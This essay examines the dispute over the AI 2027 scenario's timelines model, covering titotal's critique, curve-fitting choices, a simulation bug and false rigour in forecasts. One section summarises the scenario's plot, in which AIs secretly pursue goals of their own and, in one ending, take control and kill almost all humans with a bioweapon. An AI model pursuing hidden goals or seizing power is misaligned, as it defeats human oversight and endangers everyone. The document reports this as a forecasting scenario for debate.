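# Whether to publicise toy forecasting models and narrative scenarios when their numbers are weak

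## Toy models, scenarios and the dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a detailed story in which artificial intelligence passes the human level in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published it online on 3 April 2025, along with several research papers and the code for a simulation that forecasts one event in the story, the arrival of an AI that outperforms the best programmers. The story spread far beyond the specialists who usually read such forecasts. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal examined the simulation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). He concluded that its authors had presented poor work as rigorous.

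The argument that followed was partly about code and partly about the more general question of whether people who have a vivid story about the future, and a weak model that seems to support it, should widely publicise both.

### Toy models, forecasts and scenarios

A toy model is a deliberately simplified model that helps show how assumptions lead to results, but whose outputs nobody has shown to match the world. For example, a parent might calculate what a child's savings account will hold in eighteen years by assuming the same deposit every month and a constant interest rate. The real balance will differ, but the calculation still shows how much more a change in the interest rate matters over eighteen years than over two.

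A forecast is a claim about how likely a future event is, or when it will happen. "A 70% chance of rain tomorrow" is a forecast, and anyone can check a long run of such forecasts by seeing whether it rained on about 70% of the days they covered.

A scenario is a concrete account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability attached. For example, a family might talk through what they would do if they missed the last train and the station hotel was full. Even if they think this is unlikely, they may realise that they should write down a taxi number.

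People judge toy models, forecasts and scenarios by different standards. A toy model is faulty if its results do not follow from its assumptions, and a forecaster does badly if their predictions are repeatedly wrong. A scenario can be worth having even if nothing like it ever happens. The AI Futures Project published all three together, and much of the dispute over AI 2027 is about which standard applies.

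### Mode, median and repeated sampling

The title of AI 2027 caused a good deal of confusion, and a small example clears most of it up. Suppose a builder's record suggests these chances for finishing a kitchen:

| Month | Chance of finishing in that month | Chance of finishing by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| March | 30% | 30% |
| April | 15% | 45% |
| May | 10% | 55% |
| June | 10% | 65% |
| July | 10% | 75% |
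| August or later | 25% | 100% |

March is the mode, the single most likely month for the builder to finish. The median, the date by which the chance of finishing reaches 50%, falls in May. A customer who hears "most likely March" and plans a dinner for 1 April has a 70% chance of finding the work unfinished. The mode and median differ because a job can overrun by months but can hardly finish months early. Forecasts of new technology tend to be lopsided in the same way, since the earliest possible date is close and the latest may be decades away.

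Forecasters of a technology that does not exist yet have no past cases to go by, so they often estimate separate inputs and let a computer combine them. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the paper behind the disputed simulation, uses this method. One input is the time needed to make a sufficiently skilled AI coder fast and cheap enough. The paper's middle estimate is 4 months, with an 80% chance that the answer lies between half a month and 30 months. The computer draws a random value for each input, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this many times. The share of dates that fall before the end of 2027 is the model's probability for that deadline.

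Most of the input ranges in the simulation were lognormal, which means they stretch much further above the median than below it. Some runs therefore end very late, which helps push the median result past the mode. A single run with every input at its median also need not give the median of all the runs because, as titotal points out, the median of a sum of lognormal quantities is larger than the sum of their medians. Repeated sampling carries the forecasters' uncertainty about each input through to the result, but it adds no evidence about the inputs and cannot show whether the equations that join them are right.

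### What the AI Futures Project published

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to work on governance at OpenAI and wrote a well-regarded AI scenario in 2021. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of AI 2027, according to the group's *About Us* page, and the blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style.

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AIs become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. Lifland retold the plot in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In early 2027 the AIs are close to automating coding, and China steals the leading model. Within about a year the AIs have improved one another to superintelligence, meaning they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the AIs are pursuing goals of their own. Someone leaks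 a memo, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

The story splits into two endings after that vote. In the "race" ending, the company continues, the AIs end up running nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works, though nobody involved could have been confident that it would. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but could not make one realistic. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were.

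The story came with five supplements, on computing power, timelines, "takeoff" (the step from automated coding to superintelligence), the goals AIs might acquire, and security. AI Futures Project collects them on its *Research* page and introduces them as "the detailed research supporting these predictions". titotal's critique addresses only the timelines supplement.

That supplement estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic define this as an AI system that the company could use, with 5% of its computing budget, to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each doing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Their main data came from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West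 and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a set success rate. For a 50% success rate, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues put that of o3, a leading model of 2025, at around 110 minutes. They found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

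Lifland and Jurkovic used the stricter 80% success rate, which gave them a starting point of 15 minutes, and made two models. One, "time-horizon extension", carries METR's trend forward until the tasks are long enough to imply a superhuman coder. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date at which AIs would reach roughly the best human level on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. It then adds time for each remaining difference between the test and the real job, such as huge codebases or the lack of ready-made feedback. On top of both sits an all-things-considered forecast, in which the forecasters adjust by judgement for whatever the models leave out, such as geopolitics. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, supplied separate estimates. These were the medians in April 2025, with 80% ranges in brackets:

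| Arrival of a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Kokotajlo and colleagues stated their purpose on the front page: "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They denied that the story was a recommendation, called the task impossible, and compared it to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, which is worth doing even though the real war would go differently. Lifland gave AXRP further reasons for writing the scenario: few people had worked through an AI future from start to finish, a concrete version gives critics something to disagree with, and a story reaches a wide audience and feels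 "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the supplements turn the scenario from "cool story to research-backed debate contribution". Yet the story's dates did not come from the simulation. The first draft was written in early 2024, more than a year before METR's paper. By the time the timelines forecast was ready, moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little. Lifland describes the timelines and takeoff forecasts as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

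### Why 2027

The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion when the writing began. Alexander said in the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had since moved to 2028 and that other members of the team had later ones. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would be annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about a fifth of possible futures would move faster.

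So 2027 was the authors' mode, not their median. The table supports this, although the time-horizon model did have a median of 2027. Every all-things-considered median is later, because the forecasters did not fully trust their own models. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* recounts that Lifland, for example, put some weight on the model being flawed or missing factors. His median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the mental work people do) was 2031. In April 2025, readers could find most of this in the supplement or Alexander's post. The authors added a plain statement of it to the front page on 22 November 2025, "to prevent misunderstandings".

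### From publication to the long reply

The authors asked for criticism from the start, and AI Futures Project promised $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. Lifland revised the timelines model in May, which moved its two medians to 2029 and 2030, but the new version appeared on the website only in June, without an announcement.

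titotal had meant to ignore the whole thing and wait for the predictions to fail. He changed his mind because it kept spreading. He corresponded with the team for some weeks, had Lifland check his draft for factual errors, and posted the critique on 19 June 2025. He claimed familiarity with computational modelling and no special expertise in AI.

Lifland replied the same day in a comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He conceded several mistakes, including that a graph the team had circulated did not represent the model, and awarded titotal $500. He still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and the model, despite its flaws, the "least bad" one available. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised the critique and remarked that the way to get one like it is to post a long wrong answer on the internet. Another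 reply, *The practical value of flawed models*, criticised titotal for focusing on the few people who react too strongly to AI forecasts and ignoring the many who do nothing.

AI Futures Project gave its full answer in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The group rejected most of the criticisms but accepted some. It reported that corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few it had found itself, had moved one version's median more than two years later. It also added a disclaimer to the supplement about how much the forecast relies on intuition. At the end of that month it released a successor, the AI Futures Model. The forecasts have kept changing, and in November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 after all.

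### What titotal objects to

titotal's position is narrower than the title of his post suggests. He objects to treating a shoddy toy model as rigorous research, "stapling" it to a story, and promoting the pair until they go viral. He objects most to people then basing life decisions on the model, which he says he has seen happen. He has nothing against speculative stories, some of which he has written himself, or against toy models, which he calls a useful intellectual exercise even when they are shoddy.

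He bases this on a standard from physics. A model should have either "strong conceptual justifications" or a record of matching existing data before anyone acts on its predictions, and he thinks this one has neither. He offers no model of his own because he expects it would be shaky too, and he advises people to make plans that hold up however AI turns out.

titotal drew six different curves that arguably fit METR's data, endorsed none of them, and observed that most reach a superhuman coder within ten years. The criticism therefore doesn't imply that superhuman coders are far off. The AI Futures Project said it liked the section with these curves and agreed with titotal's advice about robust plans.

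### Four separate questions

Whether the model is weak depends on its equations, its data and its fit to the past. A person can settle much of this without considering who read the scenario.

Whether the model and scenario mislead depends on how readers interpret them. A weak model may mislead nobody if it is plainly labelled, while a good one can mislead thousands of readers who mistake the mode for the median. titotal thinks a casual reader will see the graphs and assume that solid evidence supports them. The AI Futures Project replies that it never claimed to have the kind of evidence physicists have, and that it described the story only as "informed by" trends and other sources.

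Lifland also thinks people make better decisions with a flawed model plus intuition than with intuition alone. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which has a large cost now and benefits spread over a whole career. That person has to assume something about when AGI will come, if only by ignoring it. Lifland could be right even if the package misleads some readers, but bad enough numbers could make people's guesses worse however candidly they are presented.

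Finally, publicity has both benefits and drawbacks. titotal looked at the code because the story kept spreading, and the authors fixed a bug as a result. But by then the story had reached a great many people who would never read a long post about lognormal distributions or the reply to it.

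## What makes the quantitative part of a forecast weak

A forecasting model can go wrong in several unrelated ways. Its makers may choose one curve when others fit the data just as well, or treat a number as exact when they know it only roughly. Their code may have bugs, and some of the inputs may be guesses that no present data can test. The timelines model had all four weaknesses, and they call for different remedies. A programmer can fix a bug quickly, but nobody can yet measure how long a future AI will need to learn its way around a large codebase.

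### From a time horizon to a date

Most of the dispute was about the time-horizon version, which has only a few steps. Lifland and Jurkovic began with 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Each then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was about a month and a half of working time, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but he raised the figure to ten years because METR's test tasks are tidier than real ones, and the people METR timed were not always experts and did not know the code beforehand.

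The number of doublings still to come depends on the ratio of the required horizon to 15 minutes. Ten doublings turn 15 minutes into 256 hours, which is almost exactly Jurkovic's requirement. Reaching Lifland's requirement takes about sixteen doublings.

The forecasters put the current doubling time at about 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. This was a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months and its figure of 3.5 months since the start of 2024, which was based on only a few models. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic gave these 50%, 40% and 10% respectively.

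The simulation then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap, and subtracts about one because companies have better models in-house than they have released. It also speeds up the whole process in every run to allow for AIs helping with AI research, so even the runs labelled "exponential" grow faster than exponentially. The authors added a note about this in December 2025, after titotal complained about the label.

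### A curve that ends at 45 months

Write T for the first doubling time. With exponential growth, n doublings take nT months. With the superexponential rule they take T + 0.9T + 0.81T and so on, which adds up to

T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

However large n is, the bracket stays below 1, so the total stays below 10T. With T at 4.5 months, the curve fits any number of doublings into 45 months. titotal rearranged the sum to give the time horizon at a given date. With t in months, his equation is

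horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. Beyond that the equation stops making sense. When titotal computed its value for 2030, the result had an imaginary part.

| Start | Target | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 256 hours (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 working years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
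| 15 nanoseconds | 256 hours | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

The last row is a stress test in which the AI starts at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. That is 60 billion times shorter, so the AI needs about 36 more doublings. These delay the superhuman coder by more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but by little more than one year on the superexponential curve.

These figures leave out the further speed-up from AI-assisted research. A Reddit user tried the nanosecond start in the full simulation, and titotal reported the result. The most likely date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035. A little under half of the runs were superexponential, and these all finish within a few years wherever they start, so the most likely date did not change. The median moved because it falls among the slower runs.

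Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the experiment had exposed a fault, since nobody would give a 5.8% chance to a superhuman coder arriving in 2025 if AIs could only do tasks of 15 nanoseconds. But he thought the fault was harmless in practice. The forecasters chose their probabilities for a world in which AIs could already do tasks of several minutes, and the reasons for expecting acceleration apply only from about that point. The simulation always started at 15 minutes, so it never entered the range where it fails. He also didn't mind the infinity, because he thought "Obvious Nonsense" was an acceptable output for a model that has hit a singularity.

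The AI Futures Project replied that the test shortens the AI's horizon but wrongly leaves its doubling time unchanged. If doublings get easier as AIs improve, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time, which would shift the whole curve to the right. Under the 10% rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would then take about 16 years and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years, so the absurd result no longer follows.

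It does not remove the property that produced it, which also affects the forecast from the real starting point. Lifland's required horizon is about 80 times Jurkovic's. This difference moves the date by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by less than eight months on the superexponential one. So in nearly half the runs, the date hardly depends on how capable a superhuman coder has to be, and depends instead on T and the 10% rule.

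### Why growth might be faster than exponential

One of the reasons the supplement gave for the superexponential curve was that the delay between finishing a model and releasing it had shrunk. titotal showed that a shrinking delay would instead mean true progress has been slower than it looks, because the early models were older than their release dates suggest. Lifland agreed and withdrew the argument.

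Another reason was the recent speed-up in METR's data. titotal answered that it could be a blip, or a change to a faster but still exponential trend. In its reply, the AI Futures Project accepted that the speed-up was not strong evidence and relied on two conceptual arguments instead.

The first argument begins with an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. Its time horizon would be infinite, because it would not start to fail at any length. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must have been faster than exponential at some stage. Kwa and colleagues had made the same point in the METR paper. The April supplement had mentioned the idea only in a footnote and doubted it, because METR grades AIs on whether they succeed, not on whether they beat people.

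titotal does not accept it either. Taken literally, he says, an infinite horizon would mean doing a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. The AI Futures Project answers that the horizon measures tasks by how long people take over them, so an AI that can do everything people can do, reliably and quickly enough, has no upper limit. Some of this disagreement is about the definition. Anyone who thinks of the horizon as the number of steps in a task will expect every AI to fail somewhere.

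The other argument is that an AI needs fewer new skills to double the length of the tasks it can do when those tasks are already long. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that can do these things for a thousand years has little left to learn. Zvi finds this convincing for people too, because someone who can reliably keep up an effort for a year has solved most of the problem of keeping it up for ten. titotal suspects the reverse for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones.

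Both arguments are reasonable grounds for expecting the curve to bend somewhere, but neither establishes where, and only the stretch between 15 minutes and 256 hours matters for Jurkovic's forecast. Lifland's intuition is that substantial acceleration begins when tasks take weeks or months, near the end of that stretch. He tried to test the 10% rule by estimating how hard each doubling would be before looking at what his estimates implied. They suggested that the rule was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He found no better curve that was as simple, so he kept the same type in the next model and reduced the median rate to 8%. He also said that the group should have originally given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance.

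### Six curves through the same data

METR's graph had 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the superexponential curve, which fitted best when each doubling of the time horizon took 8.4% less time than the last. The other was his own equation, in which growth speeds up more gently. He could see almost no difference in how well they matched the past data, but by 2030 the superexponential curve gives an infinite time horizon, while his equation gives a few months.

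Each of his six curves comes with a story that someone might tell in its defence. He read off when each would reach the two forecasters' requirements:

| Story behind the curve | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, starting from the 2024–25 rate | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with research speed-ups and Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
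| The faster 2024–25 rate is the new normal and stays constant | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, as in titotal's own equation | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at tasks of about ten hours | never | never |

The answers titotal published in June 2025 ranged from about a year away to never. He acknowledges that some of the stories behind them require ignoring inconvenient data points. For example, the early models had horizons of a few seconds, and someone who thinks such short tasks are meaningless can leave them out and get a steeper curve. Kwa and colleagues chose to fit nothing more elaborate than an exponential, and titotal thinks they were right, given so few data points.

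Lifland defended the published curve by saying that, if growth is superexponential at all, titotal's gentler equation seemed less plausible to him. He granted that the choice was "fairly arbitrary". Zvi replied that everybody involved knew the data allowed many curves and that forecasters use much more than METR's data points. Both conceded that the data did not determine the curve. The forecasters chose it using their own judgement, so a good fit gives a reader who doubts that judgement no reason to accept the curve.

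Forecasters can respond to this weakness by giving weight to more than one assumption or method. The timelines model did this to some extent by including three kinds of growth, but it gave little or no weight to two of titotal's six stories (the slower METR trend and the levelling-off). The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) goes further. Each forecaster gives weights to three methods of estimating when AI will fully automate coding, and the model combines the answers.

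### Numbers entered as if they were certain

The simulation drew a new doubling time for each run but fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes and the superexponential rate at 10%. METR's graph showed error bars around the 15 minutes, and the 10% was a round number that wasn't based on any measurement.

titotal considered the fixed 10% the more serious omission, and the formula shows why. For ten doublings from a 4.5-month start, a rate of 5% gives 36 months and a rate of 20% gives 20. The point at which the horizon becomes infinite moves from 90 months to about 22.

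When Lifland added uncertainty about the rate in May 2025, the medians of both versions of the model moved by one month. That is much less than you would expect from titotal's complaint, although the range around a median can widen without moving it. The AI Futures Project called a range for the starting horizon plausible but expected it to make little difference. That must be right for the exponential curve, because halving the starting horizon would move the answer by one doubling, or 4.5 months.

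A subtler problem is how the forecasters chose the doubling time. titotal argued that they had estimated the current rate and then used it as the long-run one. Technologies with steady long-run trends, such as computer chips, often improve faster or slower than the trend for a year or two, and a forecast that starts in a fast year will predict dates that are too early. Zvi objected that this assumes there is a normal rate to return to, when the forecasters' thesis is that progress will keep accelerating. He agreed, though, that nearly all the parameters should have been more uncertain, and said the same of most AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project accepted that the model somewhat understated its uncertainty and pointed to the wider ranges in its all-things-considered forecasts.

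### A bug that showed up in the past

A backcast, which runs a model's equations backwards in time, is an easy way to test a model of this kind. If the equations describe how AI progress works, the result should roughly match history. The model was published without this test. titotal ran it and found that the model implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate, printed in the supplement, was that AI tools had made research on algorithms only 3% to 30% faster.

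The error was in how the simulation calculated the speed-up from AI-assisted research. It multiplies the pace of research by a number that starts at about 1.1 and, in Lifland's version, reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland intended only the part above 1 to grow smoothly, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied the same smooth growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code produced a multiplier of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. For earlier dates, the intended multiplier approaches 1, meaning no help from AI, but the coded one drops below 1, which implies that researchers in 2022 were slower than researchers with no AI.

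titotal had taken the equation for a bad modelling choice. The AI Futures Project explained in December that it was a bug and that Lifland should have caught it. The corrected equation agrees reasonably well with estimates of how much AI helped researchers in earlier years. But those estimates came from six people working on or closely with the project, so the agreement mainly shows that the equation now matches what its makers believe.

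METR's measurements are a more independent check. With the bug in place, titotal found that the median superexponential curve did not match the historical time horizons at all and that the exponential one fit better, but still not well. Correcting the bug made the superexponential curve the closer fit, as a rough calculation without any research speed-up shows. METR's figure for GPT-3, a model from mid-2020, was 2 seconds, nearly nine halvings below 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months per halving, going back that far takes about 40 months and puts GPT-3 in late 2021, well over a year too late. Under the 10% rule, each step back is longer than the one before, so the total is about 69 months, which puts GPT-3 in mid-2019. The bug had made past progress in the model too slow, which stretched the superexponential curve much too far back in time and happened to bring the exponential one closer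 to the data.

The group acknowledged that the better fit was partly luck, since nobody had checked it in advance. It also argued against giving backcasts too much weight, because the trend is noisy, combines three sets of tasks, and depends at the early end on scores for very simple tasks. Zvi went further, arguing that the superexponential curve need not match the past because it describes something that hasn't begun yet. That defence would be fair if the model's acceleration started later, but in the April version it started on the first day of the simulation, at the same rate whether the horizon was minutes or months.

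### Guesses that nothing can test yet

The forecasters preferred the other version, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, on which the best human could average about 1.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored roughly 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores over time, assumed that it would level off at about 2, and projected that AIs would reach 1.5 some time in 2026.

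The ceiling of an S-shaped curve is very hard to estimate before the curve has clearly begun to level off. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, it came out only slightly above the level AIs had already reached. The authors reasonably rejected that fit, since METR's reference solutions score 1.0 and are not the best possible. The ceiling they used was therefore their own estimate. The supplement reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, but the authors had tried only values well above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 AIs would never reach 1.5.

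titotal then read the code and discovered that none of this fed into the simulation. The date for reaching 1.5 came from ranges that the forecasters had entered by hand, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. He first wrote that the supplement had left these ranges out, and retracted this when it turned out that a table contained them.

Lifland said that the curve had "informed" the ranges. He argued that forecasters should adjust an extrapolation when they have reason to think it is off, and he thought this one showed too little uncertainty. That is a sensible reason for his wide range, but it does not explain Jurkovic's. The supplement's stated reason for departing from the curve was that it slightly overestimated the pace of progress, which would justify a later date. Yet Jurkovic's most likely date fell in the second half of 2025, earlier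 than the curve's entire 80% range. Zvi, who has no objection to judgemental adjustment, called that forecast unreasonably fast. The group later agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point and dropped it.

After RE-Bench come the gaps between the test and the real job. Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch each estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, every gap would take:

| Gap still to cross | Lifland's median (months) | FutureSearch's median (months) |
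|---|---|---|
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's column adds up to about two years and FutureSearch's to about five. This difference is a large part of why the same model gave a median of 2028 with Lifland's inputs and 2032 with FutureSearch's. Present data cannot show who is closer. According to a footnote in the supplement, no existing test can settle these estimates, because AIs will have reached the top scores on all current tests by the time the gaps matter.

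The feedback estimate, for example, is the product of three guesses. Lifland guessed that removing intermediate feedback would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because removing that feedback is only part of the way to tasks that are very hard to judge. Then he took 10% to 50% of the result, because AIs would have learned some of the skill from earlier work. Lifland had the chatbot o3-mini combine the three ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him. The supplement gives all of this reasoning, so readers can criticise it and replace any of the guesses, but multiplying the guesses together does not make them more reliable.

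The final step, from model to all-things-considered forecast, works the same way. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027: Not So Fast*, FutureSearch says it added about a year to its 2032 median because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and the leading companies might stumble or put their effort elsewhere.

titotal concluded that the more complicated version was in many ways the worse one. Every extra part has to earn its place, he argued, and with so little data, extra parts make it easier to arrive at the answer one wanted. The AI Futures Project replied that leaving a factor out does not make it go away. The forecasters would still correct for it in their heads, where nobody could inspect the correction. Zvi took a middle position. He would think through the gaps and then keep them out of the final calculation.

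METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has far fewer parts, but it still relies on guesses, including an assumed range for each parameter and an assumption that research labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Its figures for computing power after 2030 roughly follow those of the AI Futures Model, so the two models' forecasts are not fully independent.

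### What the corrections changed

Lifland made the first set of changes in May 2025, all of them suggested or inspired by Peter Johnson. He measured the effect of each by rerunning the simulation 5,000 times, which is why the separate effects do not add up exactly:

| Change in May 2025 | Time-horizon median | Benchmarks-and-gaps median |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | 13 months later | 8 months later |
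| Superexponential growth more likely to begin at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New forecast for research labour | no change | 4 months later |
| New forecast for computing power | no change | 2 months later |
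| Uncertainty about the 10% rate | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| All changes together | 18 months later | 15 months later |

The bug that titotal's backcast had exposed was still there. All the corrections together moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029, and the bug alone accounted for about nine months of that shift. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

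These numbers give both sides some support. A model whose median moved by more than two years within eight months of publication was not a secure basis for a forecast about 2027. But 30% is still a large probability for such an event, and the authors had claimed only that 2027 was plausible. The AI Futures Project called revisions of this size normal in a young field, and noted that they can make forecasts earlier or later. It said that correcting some key estimates in an earlier model by Tom Davidson, which had inspired much of its own, would move that model's median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

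The 30% also depends on judgements in the model that contained no error to correct. The largest change in May came from a decision about how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, which had a bigger effect than the bug. At the end of the year, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor model, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, again largely because of a judgement, as the forecasters now expected less help from AI before then.

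## False rigour: when a model appears to support more than it does

A forecast has false rigour when graphs, code or precise numbers make it look better supported than it is. Readers who know that the model is weak can allow for this, but most people who come across a forecast never open the research behind it. They draw their own conclusions from the fact that the research exists.

Suppose a café owner decides on a hunch to open a second branch, then builds a spreadsheet that projects a profit of £41,350 in the third year. The arithmetic is right, and the owner believes every figure. A lender who assumes the owner based the decision on the spreadsheet will still trust the plan too much. A less precise projection would help, because a lender who reads "between a £20,000 loss and a £90,000 profit" can see how little the owner knows. The owner is dishonest only if they meant to mislead the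 lender.

How far the lender goes wrong depends on how likely the spreadsheet was to show a profit even if the branch was bad. Suppose the branch has an even chance of making money, and the owner adjusts the guesses until they look sensible. Suppose also that this process would project a profit 95% of the time for a good branch and 80% of the time for a bad one. The projection should then raise the lender's estimate of the branch's chances from 50% to only 54%. If the lender thinks a bad branch would have shown a profit just 20% of the time, the estimate rises to 83%, and the extra confidence is false rigour.

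AI 2027 is open to the same complaint if readers thought the story's dates came from the timelines model, the dates came from somewhere else, and the authors could have foreseen the mistake.

### Where the dates came from

Nobody disputes that the simulation came too late to set the dates. Lifland told AXRP that in early 2024 Kokotajlo thought AIs already seemed very good at most things other than long tasks with many steps, that companies had done little training aimed at those tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. On every benchmark Kokotajlo knew of, AIs were also on trend to reach the top score by about 2027. Kokotajlo says a rough early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model also played some part in setting the dates.

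Kokotajlo and Lifland pieced together the rest of the history during the online discussion of titotal's critique. The team had worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months, and the five supplements had quite different effects on the story:

| Supplement | Part it played in the story |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The team made the first version in early 2024 and copied its figures, and those of later versions, straight into the story |
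| AI goals | Early drafts listed several possible goals, and the team gave the story's AIs the one it thought most likely |
| Security | It confirmed that the theft of a leading model was likely and shaped details such as the cyberattacks |
| Takeoff | It supplied the milestones and the research speed-up at each one, and may have changed the pace, though the authors cannot remember |
| Timelines | It helped to move Kokotajlo's own median to 2028 but left the story's dates alone |

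A reader who assumed that the story's numbers were based on research would have been right about computing power but wrong, or at best half right, about the year 2027.

Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure built the AI 2027 website, doubted that the curve-fitting in the timelines supplement had much influence on what anyone involved believed. He compared it to a quick calculation in a blog post to check that an idea isn't completely crazy, and he wondered whether AI 2027 would have been better with no supplements at all. Kokotajlo thought this was somewhat accurate but undersold the modelling, because the team would have rewritten the story if the results had convinced them that 2027 was implausible.

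A sanity check is useful if it could have failed, and this one did change minds. Lifland's median for AGI had been in the mid-2030s a year before publication, and he told AXRP that working on the forecast had helped bring it forward to about 2031. But he also said in the discussion that he had probably tuned the inputs to some extent to fit what he already believed, though he had tried not to. And anyone free to choose both the curve and its parameters can make a wide range of dates look reasonable, as titotal's six curves showed. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, gave real weight to the intuitions of forecasters with a good record, but he objected to having them presented as if they were a simple extrapolation of a measured trend, which would be a different kind of evidence.

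The timelines model also got far less attention than the story. Lifland estimated that it took about 5% of the effort that went into the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues report on their front page that the scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Reviewers of the later drafts also received the timelines write-up, but Lifland believed almost none of them had looked at it. The team did ask the FutureSearch forecasters to review it, mainly to get their estimates of the inputs, but nobody raised the problems titotal later found. The reviewers' names lent credibility to the whole package, including the timelines write-up, which most of them had apparently not read.

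### What readers assumed

There is little evidence about what readers believed. One participant in the discussion said that most people they had spoken to outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the supplements had not generated the story. This is only an anecdote, and it would take experiments on readers to show how common the mistake is.

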